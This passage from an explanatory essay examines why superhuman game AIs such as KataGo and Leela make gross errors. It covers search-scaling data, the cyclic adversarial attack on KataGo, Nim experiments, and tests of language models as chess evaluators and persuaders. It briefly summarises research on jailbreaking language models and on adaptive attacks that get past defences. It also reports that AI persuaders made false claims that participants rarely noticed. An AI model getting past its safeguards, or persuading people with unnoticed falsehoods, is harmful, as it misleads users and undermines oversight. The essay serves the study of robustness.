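of them. For P = 0.01, that is 49 visits out of a million, or 157 out of ten million. These few visits have to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly. If it is two moves away, 49 visits may be plenty, but if it is thirty moves away, they probably won't get there.

### Leela's inconsistencies at 1 to 3,200 visits

Fluri and colleagues repeated one of their four checks, the recommended-move check, with different amounts of search. The table shows how often Leela's evaluation changed by more than each threshold after the move it recommended.

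| Visits | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

The first hundred visits remove most of the large failures. After that, their number falls steadily but slowly. An eightfold increase, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduces the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

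The failure rates fall almost in a straight line on a log-log plot, which suggests a power law. If the rate is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of visits, the two factors correspond to α = 0.528 and α = 0.908. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of 100 would then take 100^(1/α) times as many visits, which is about 160 to 6,100 times as many. Starting from 400 visits, that means 64,000 to 2.4 million. Searches of that size would take between one and thirty seconds at the speed AlphaZero reached in its 2017 match, which would be practical in a slow game. But the upper figure is hundreds of times larger than the largest search that Fluri and colleagues measured, and nobody knows whether the power law holds that far.

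With more search, the serious failures (differences above 0.25) fell by a larger factor than the smallest differences, some of which are unavoidable drift.

This check probably also makes search look more effective than it is. A longer search gives the recommended move a larger share of the visits, so the searches before and after that move examine more of the same positions and can agree without either being right. Rotating or reflecting the board gives the network different inputs, and search seems to improve consistency less on that test. In the random samples of pawnless positions, differences above 0.25 fell only from 0.6% at 400 visits to 0.4% at 1,600, while the rate for recommended moves fell from 0.2% to 0.06%. The comparison is rough because the 400-visit and 1,600-visit pawnless samples differ in size and possibly in the number of rotations tested.

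### Meaningless stones at 1 to 50 visits

Lan and colleagues varied KataGo's search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. The table gives the share of games in which their algorithm found an error of at least 0.5, with one added stone or up to two.

| Visits | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
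| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports that KataGo with 50 visits can be made to play a losing move in 58% of these games. In the detailed results, the value attack succeeded in 58% of games and the policy attack in 68%.

KataGo's moves were easier to attack when it used a very small search than when it used none, but a larger search made them much harder to attack. The attack algorithm had to give KataGo an average of 18,347 boards per game without search, 3,309 at five visits and 89,512 at 50 visits. Lan and colleagues conclude that a few visits cannot make up for bad network outputs.

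The one-stone policy attack succeeded in 15 games at 25 visits and in 4 at 50 visits, so a few hundred visits might stop most of these attacks. But this experiment could not have found errors that survive much longer searches, because the algorithm misses any error that its examiner, KataGo with 800 visits, also makes.

### The cyclic attack at up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic attack against far larger KataGo searches. The adversary always used 600 visits. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% when KataGo used a million and 72% when KataGo used ten million.

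The last two figures come from 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 69–91% and 58–84%, overlap too much to establish how much the last tenfold increase helped. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at ten million visits but only ten at one million. Parallel threads choose positions before each other's results are available, which usually makes each visit slightly less useful. But the decline from 97.3% is clear, and KataGo also evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

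A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits per move against professionals. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes engines more robust but "will not produce fully robust agents on its own".

The adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits. More than 600 did not help and may have hurt. This is unsurprising, since its search assumes that KataGo plays without search, and searching further gains little when that assumption is wrong.

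### Shallow traps

Tree search can also miss a refutation that is only a few moves deep. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) call a position a level-k trap if a player has just moved into it and the opponent can now force a win within k half-moves. A minimax search of k + 1 half-moves that starts before the mistake is certain to find the trap.

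Such traps are common in chess. The researchers examined the position after 47 half-moves in each of 200 grandmaster games. In about 12% of these positions, the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers expect traps to be very rare in Go, where territory decides the game and play seldom ends abruptly.

The researchers then ran UCT on chess positions with traps. After 100,000 visits in one position, it valued the move into a level-5 trap at −0.066, when the correct value was −1. Its top-ranked move scored −0.056, so its values barely distinguished an ordinary move from a losing one. To check whether UCT had simply searched the trap too little, they started the search inside it and allowed ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT quickly identified the level-3 trap. For the level-5 and level-7 traps, its value usually stayed above −0.15, although some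 runs found the level-7 win.

In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five half-moves deep. It followed long, promising lines and missed the short win.

In these positions, UCT needed far more work than minimax to find a short forced win. The experiment does not prove that a larger search would fail, and the paper notes that UCT's values are correct in the limit. The program tested also had no policy network. Leela's network can direct visits to a winning check straight away, so its error rates should be much lower. But Leela made the same kind of mistake when it recommended the rook move to e8 and overlooked the mating reply.

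### Games in which deeper search plays worse

In chess and Go, more search usually improves play, even if slowly. There are other games in which it makes play worse. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved this for minimax on an infinite class of artificial games. In these games, every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones. The evaluation function returns one of finitely many scores, and its errors at different positions are independent. With very few exceptions, the probability of choosing a good move approaches

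m / (m + n)

as the search gets deeper, provided it never reaches the end of the game. That is the probability of picking a good move at random. The deeper the search, the more likely it is that all moves receive the same score, so the program has nothing to choose by.

The effect also occurs in a game that was not designed to produce it. In Pearl's game, two players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and throwing one half away, and the last square decides the winner. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) evaluated positions by the number of ones left on the board. Deeper search tended to help with up to seven moves left, but in longer games it increasingly often made the decision worse, even though the evaluation became much more accurate towards the end.

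Nau pointed out that chess does not appear to behave like this. One explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other, so a player who is winning before a move is usually still winning after it, whereas in Pearl's game the squares are independent. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues instead that deeper search helps as long as it reaches positions where errors are less likely. That is hard to reconcile with Pearl's game, but their model lets positions have many values, not just a win or a loss. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later combined the explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, they found that deeper search does most harm when there are many moves, neighbouring positions differ a lot and the evaluation has few possible scores. Some parts of chess met these conditions, but the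 game as a whole did not.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to UCT. In their artificial games, a winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses with probability γ. They proved that at γ = 1, more search can make UCT's choices worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly. The proof requires

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)),

which forces UCT to examine all moves about equally. For 400 visits, c would have to be at least 2,300. Ramanujan and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in chess, so the theorem has no direct bearing on a sensibly configured engine.

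Their experiments are more worrying, because at γ = 1 more search reduced accuracy at every value of c they tried. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost vanished. They used Stockfish to estimate γ in thousands of chess positions and found values above 0.9 in 40–50% of them. This probably overstates the danger, because they ignored draws and so counted a move that changes Stockfish's score from slightly above zero to slightly below as a loss. They also sampled the evaluation of each artificial position independently, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in real games.

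KataGo lost to the cyclic attack less often when it searched more, so search pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse play, is a poor explanation for the attack. KataGo's errors are also strongly correlated. It misjudges one cyclic position after another in the same direction, so additional visits mostly repeat the same wrong estimate.

### Which errors search can remove

More search removes errors quickly when a short line of plausible moves leads to the end of the game or to a position that the network evaluates correctly. KataGo's premature passes stop at 32 visits because the game ends immediately after them. In four-piece chess endgames, Leela made an eighth as many mistakes with 1,600 visits as with 400. More search probably also removes most errors caused by meaningless stones quickly, since the right move is usually obviously good once the search tries it.

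Errors last longer when the line contains a move that the policy network considers very unlikely. By the formula above, if the move's probability is ten times lower, the search takes a hundred times longer to try it, and a line with several such moves takes even longer. For example, Leela failed to solve Plaskett's puzzle in 60 million visits. The disagreements between rotated boards also shrink slowly, but most are small and few would change a move.

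At any practical budget, search does not reliably correct a misjudgement that covers a whole family of positions. In a fortress, there may be no later event to reveal the error. In a cyclic-group game, the capture of the ring reveals it, but KataGo has to see the capture while the ring can still be saved, and almost every position before the capture looks won. Search becomes more useful once training has corrected part of the misjudgement. Against a KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions, a retrained adversary's win rate fell from 47% at 4,096 visits to 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

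## Whether other superhuman systems should be expected to fail this way

KataGo remained vulnerable to attacks on rings after years of training, after targeted retraining, and with searches of up to ten million visits. Other superhuman systems may have weaknesses of the same kind. The argument for expecting them goes like this:

1. A rating, like most measures of ability, is an average over the situations that come up in a test.
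2. Training covers only some of the kinds of situation that a system can meet.
3. A system can therefore have an excellent average and still make gross errors elsewhere.
4. Other AI systems also learn from limited experience, and people also judge them by averages.
5. So other systems probably make similar errors, and where nobody can check the answers, nobody will notice.

The first point is true of ratings by definition. The second is easy to overstate. KataGo trained on about 57 million games, or about 17 billion positions at 300 moves per game, which is a tiny fraction of all possible positions. But a network can judge a position well without having seen it, and KataGo judges most new positions very well. The question is whether there are whole kinds of position that a system has not learned to judge, as KataGo had not learned to judge large rings. Nobody can count these in advance, so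 the argument depends on examples.

### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose a system makes a gross error in 0.09% of its decisions. This is the share of random pawnless positions in which Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 when Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected the board. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000 ≈ 59%.

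Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 decisions fall into 20 groups of 50 similar ones, and the system gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The probability of any error is then only 1 − 0.9991^20, or about 1.8%, but errors come fifty at a time. The expected number of errors is 0.9 whether they are independent or grouped. KataGo's errors with rings are closer to the grouped case.

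The rate also depends on which situations are in the sample. Leela's 0.09% comes from boards with pieces scattered at random. In positions from master games, the other three checks each found differences of that size in at most 0.03% of cases. A rate of 0.03% would give a probability of 26% instead of 59%. A change in evaluation doesn't always lead to a bad move, either.

A system's average performance is almost irrelevant when its opponent can choose the situations it faces. Large, unsafe rings of stones are rare in ordinary Go games, but the cyclic adversary produced one in nearly every game.

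### AlphaZero's method applied to Nim

In a game with a simple known solution, researchers can check every decision. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained small AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The smallest version starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Writing these numbers in binary shows who is winning:

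| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s. Here two columns are odd, and taking the whole heap of 9 makes them all even. Any reply makes at least one column odd again, and the first player can then make them all even.

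With five heaps, the value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was above 60% with six heaps and close to the 50% expected from guessing with seven. The policy network for seven heaps was also hardly better than random. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

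Nim is difficult for these networks because a single counter can reverse the result. If one heap is hidden, the other heaps don't show who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication. Learning half of the rule for Nim therefore doesn't help a network, and its poor estimates then produce misleading training games.

Search did not always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. After 4.2 million visits, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times, although the five-heap game has only 3,840 positions. In a six-heap position where the policy network gave a lower probability to its wrong move, search found the winning move after 65,536 visits.

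### What Nim can and cannot show

These programs were not superhuman, since a person who knows the winning rule for Nim would beat them from any winning position with seven heaps. Zhou and Riis used small networks, only 50 to 100 visits per move in training and a limited range of settings, and they do not claim that the method could never master the game. Their result gives the argument narrower support, because a program's rating rose while its judgement of positions in general stayed close to guessing.

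They distinguish between a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an "expert", which finds the best move in every position. Suppose Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, and after that there are no real decisions left. A program can become a champion by memorising that one move. An expert must also find the right move when the heap of two remains but some single counters are gone. It must take both counters from the heap if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd.

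By this standard, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was neither. It could not stay within familiar positions from the start of the game, because the adversary led it into unfamiliar ones.

Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to test whether the networks were the problem. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position. The tables chose the best move about twice as often as the policy network but were no better at identifying who was winning, so the networks explain only part of the difficulty. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, and the program learned to play well within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that game is always to take one counter, which is easier to learn than Nim's strategy for many reasons besides the absence of a parity rule.

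Changing the network's input can make Nim easier to learn. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) proposes showing the network recent positions as well as the current one. If all columns were even before the opponent's move, only the heap that changed can have made any of them odd, so the network no longer has to add up every heap. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that sees only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn this local rule. Choosing this input required someone to understand the game, as with KataGo's ladder input.

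The Nim paper also describes a failure by Leela, a superhuman chess engine. In a position from a game against Stockfish 12, White had a forced checkmate in five moves, and Leela had not found it after more than a million visits. The policy network gave the first move a probability of 16.5%, so the search probably explored a later move in the line too little.

### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports a similar test on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left square loses. Programs that solve both games exactly can check every move.

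The AlphaZero-style program chose a best move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four, 60.9% on a 9-by-10 Chomp board and 47.4% on a 10-by-11 board. It made at least one mistake in every game across the three sets of 60. Some of the Connect Four mistakes may have been harmless, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and would score a slower winning move as a mistake. But in the researchers' example game, the true value of the position switches repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

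In rectangular Chomp, which has no simple rule like Nim's, giving the network recent positions did not help, but training it on the solver's best moves did. On the 10-by-11 board, the program then played 60 games from the starting position without a mistake, but it chose a wrong move in six of 35 positions reached by random moves. The sample is small, but it fits the distinction between a champion and an expert.

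Kong and colleagues did not test their programs against people, so these are not examples of superhuman play either. But the experiments do show that this training method has trouble outside Go.

### Whether Go is a special case

Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024) describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The search starts with random arrangements of the players and the ball and changes them little by little. For each arrangement, it measures how much better a reference program would do than TiZero. It groups the arrangements by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in and keeps the worst cases it finds for each area, so that the collected failures are varied. One of the published examples involves the offside rule.

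TiZero was among the best programs for this game, but that doesn't make it better than people. The search can also place the players anywhere, as Lan and colleagues did with Go stones. Its results show that TiZero handles some situations badly, but not that an opponent could bring them about.

The cyclic attack on KataGo is much stronger evidence, because the adversary starts from an empty board and wins nearly every game. Go may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. A ring can grow to any size, whether it is in danger depends on stones all around it, and losing it can decide the game at once. The adversary can also play badly for a hundred moves and still have a chance to win, whereas a chess player who did that would usually be checkmated.

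Attempts to attack chess programs partly fit this explanation. Timbers and colleagues could exploit an early AlphaZero chess network but not the later ones, though they may have failed only because they needed a better curriculum. Chess engines misjudge fortresses as badly as KataGo misjudges rings, but an opponent who reaches a fortress usually gets only a draw.

### Methods that aim for unexploitable play

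In poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, a predictable player gives away information, so ordinary opponents can punish weaknesses that would survive in Go. Researchers therefore have a different goal for these games, and many of the strongest methods try to approach a Nash equilibrium. Some do this by tracking how much better each alternative choice would have been and averaging the strategies used throughout training, which keeps the program from cycling through the same strategies.

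If such a method reached an exact equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program's exploitability would be zero. It would still make errors in positions that never arise against it, but no opponent could profit from them.

In large games, programs have to simplify the game or use networks to estimate values, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting errors. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games, such as the simplified poker that Timbers and colleagues used. In larger games, they have to train attackers, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker found no weakness. Still, there is good reason to expect programs that use these game-solving methods to have fewer exploitable errors than KataGo. The guarantee would not apply to an AI system that writes software or advises a patient, because those tasks are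 not contests between two players with opposite interests.

### Language models as chess evaluators

Language models learn from an enormous variety of human writing, while KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, so a language model's training data should have fewer gaps. But where a language model outperforms experts, human writing contains few examples of work at its level, and developers often rely on further training with narrower rewards.

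A broad training set can also have gaps that are easy to miss. In late 2025, Hu and colleagues had six language models evaluate chess positions and transformed versions of them. One transformation rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees. The most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs, and the least consistent did so for 1.6%.

The models often misread the rotated boards. They gave no evaluation for 1,367 of them, almost always because they classified the position as illegal. In 818 cases, the reason given was that one side had more than one king, though each side had exactly one. Rotation had usually moved the white king to the far end of the board, where it seldom stands in published games.

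The other tests were easier. The table's second column gives the average distance from Stockfish's evaluation. The third gives the share of pairs whose scores differed by more than three pawns after the researchers exchanged the colours, reflected the board or described it in words. This share excludes refusals and claims of forced mate. The last column shows how often each model rejected illegal positions.

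| Model | Average error | Inconsistent pairs | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3 pawns | 13.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.6 pawns | 17.2% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 3.9 pawns | 16.5% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4.4 pawns | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0 pawns | 39.6% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.4 pawns | 40.9% | 55.6% |

An evaluator whose average error exceeds the value of a knight is a weak judge of chess. It will inevitably be somewhat inconsistent, because two evaluations with errors that large will often disagree. None of the models tested has an excellent average, so the results are little evidence about whether a system that does can still make gross errors. The two least accurate models were also by far the least consistent, which suggests that consistency improves with ability, although six models are too few to establish this.

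The table also shows that a consistency check can miss much of a model's error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluations of a board and its colour-swapped version differed by about 2 pawns on average, but its evaluations of the original boards differed from Stockfish's by about 3.4 pawns. A good part of its error must therefore have been the same on both boards.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that reasoned before answering. It was one of the two least consistent, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to show how reasoning affects consistency. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

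### Scale, reasoning time and deliberate attacks

Studies of attacks on language models from 2025 and 2026 generally suggest that size alone does not reliably protect a model. Larger models tend to benefit more from training on examples of attacks. Longer reasoning prevents many attacks but not all, and attackers who adapt to a defence can often get past it. Similarly, search and retraining both helped KataGo but did not remove its weakness.

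The comparison is limited because most of these attacks try to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. Samvelyan, for example, uses an evolutionary search to generate many different prompts that lead to unwanted answers. Success shows that the developer's training did not cover those prompts, but not that the model makes gross errors in a task it otherwise does better than experts, which would be closer to KataGo's failure.

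Fluri and colleagues also tried their consistency checks on language models and found, for instance, that GPT-4 gave contradictory forecasts. GPT-4 was not a superhuman forecaster, so this result has the same weakness as the chess tests.

### Persuasion, where AI now beats experts

There is good evidence that language models outperform experts at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In one, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI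 system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. KataGo is superhuman because it usually judges positions better than people do, but an AI system that persuades by making many claims quickly need not judge the truth of each claim better than an expert does.

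Hackenburg and colleagues do not describe a consistency test, but they did check whether the average hid large differences. The AI systems were ahead on all ten policy issues, and no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. These comparisons would reveal a weakness that affects a whole issue or a large group of participants, but probably not a rare one. Nobody tried to find conversations in which the AI systems would fail badly.

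The study also found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A system could therefore score very well on persuasion while making many factual errors that go unnoticed.

Researchers could fairly easily add a consistency test by having the same system argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others, then comparing its factual claims. If it claims in one conversation that a tax raised revenue and in another that the same tax lowered it, at least one claim is false.

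### Checkers and repairs

Some fields can check answers without relying on human judgement. In formal mathematics, a small program called a proof checker verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules. An AI system may have blind spots when it looks for proofs, but the checker rejects any invalid proof it proposes. The formal statement may still not express what the mathematician meant, so a person has to read it.

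Unlike tablebases, proof checkers are not limited to small cases. Most work has no comparable way to check results. Programmers can test software, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and there is no equivalent for a political argument or a long-term business plan.

Developers can also repair a system after it fails, while the adversaries in the Go experiments trained against a frozen copy. A company that sees the same attack several times can block it, limit how often an account may use the system, or release a new version, which makes a known attack less useful. KataGo's history suggests that such repairs often leave related attacks open. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the failure. A lost game of Go is obvious, but participants in the persuasion study mostly could not tell when their partner was wrong.

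### Three separate predictions

The prediction that other superhuman systems will fail this way can mean that they make errors, that someone could find those errors with little effort, or that the errors matter in use. The first is very likely to be true for any complex task, but it is the least informative, since human experts make errors too. It is more interesting if the errors are so gross that a beginner would avoid them. Go provides clear examples of such errors, and chess provides some. Outside board games, hardly anyone has run tests that would reveal them in systems that outperform experts, so the prediction remains plausible but unconfirmed.

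How much effort it takes to find such failures depends on access and on how easily an attacker can recognise success. The genetic algorithm that searched for inconsistent chess positions needed 50,000 evaluations per run. The cyclic adversary took 14% of the estimated computation for KataGo's training, which is manageable for a Go program, but the same share for a leading language model would be a huge amount of computation. The Go researchers also had their own copy of KataGo and an automatic score at the end of every game. To search for failures in persuasion, an attacker would need either human participants for every trial or a reliable simulation of them. However, an attack on a commercial system might not need much computation if someone finds it by chance and it is simple enough for others to copy.

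How much an error matters depends on who encounters it and how often. A system that makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.09% makes about 900 errors a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Copies of the same system also share their errors, so a second copy does not provide an independent check. KataGo's weakness to rings did little harm to players who used it for ordinary analysis, because such rings are rare. But someone who bet on KataGo against any opponent would start losing money once an opponent learned the attack.
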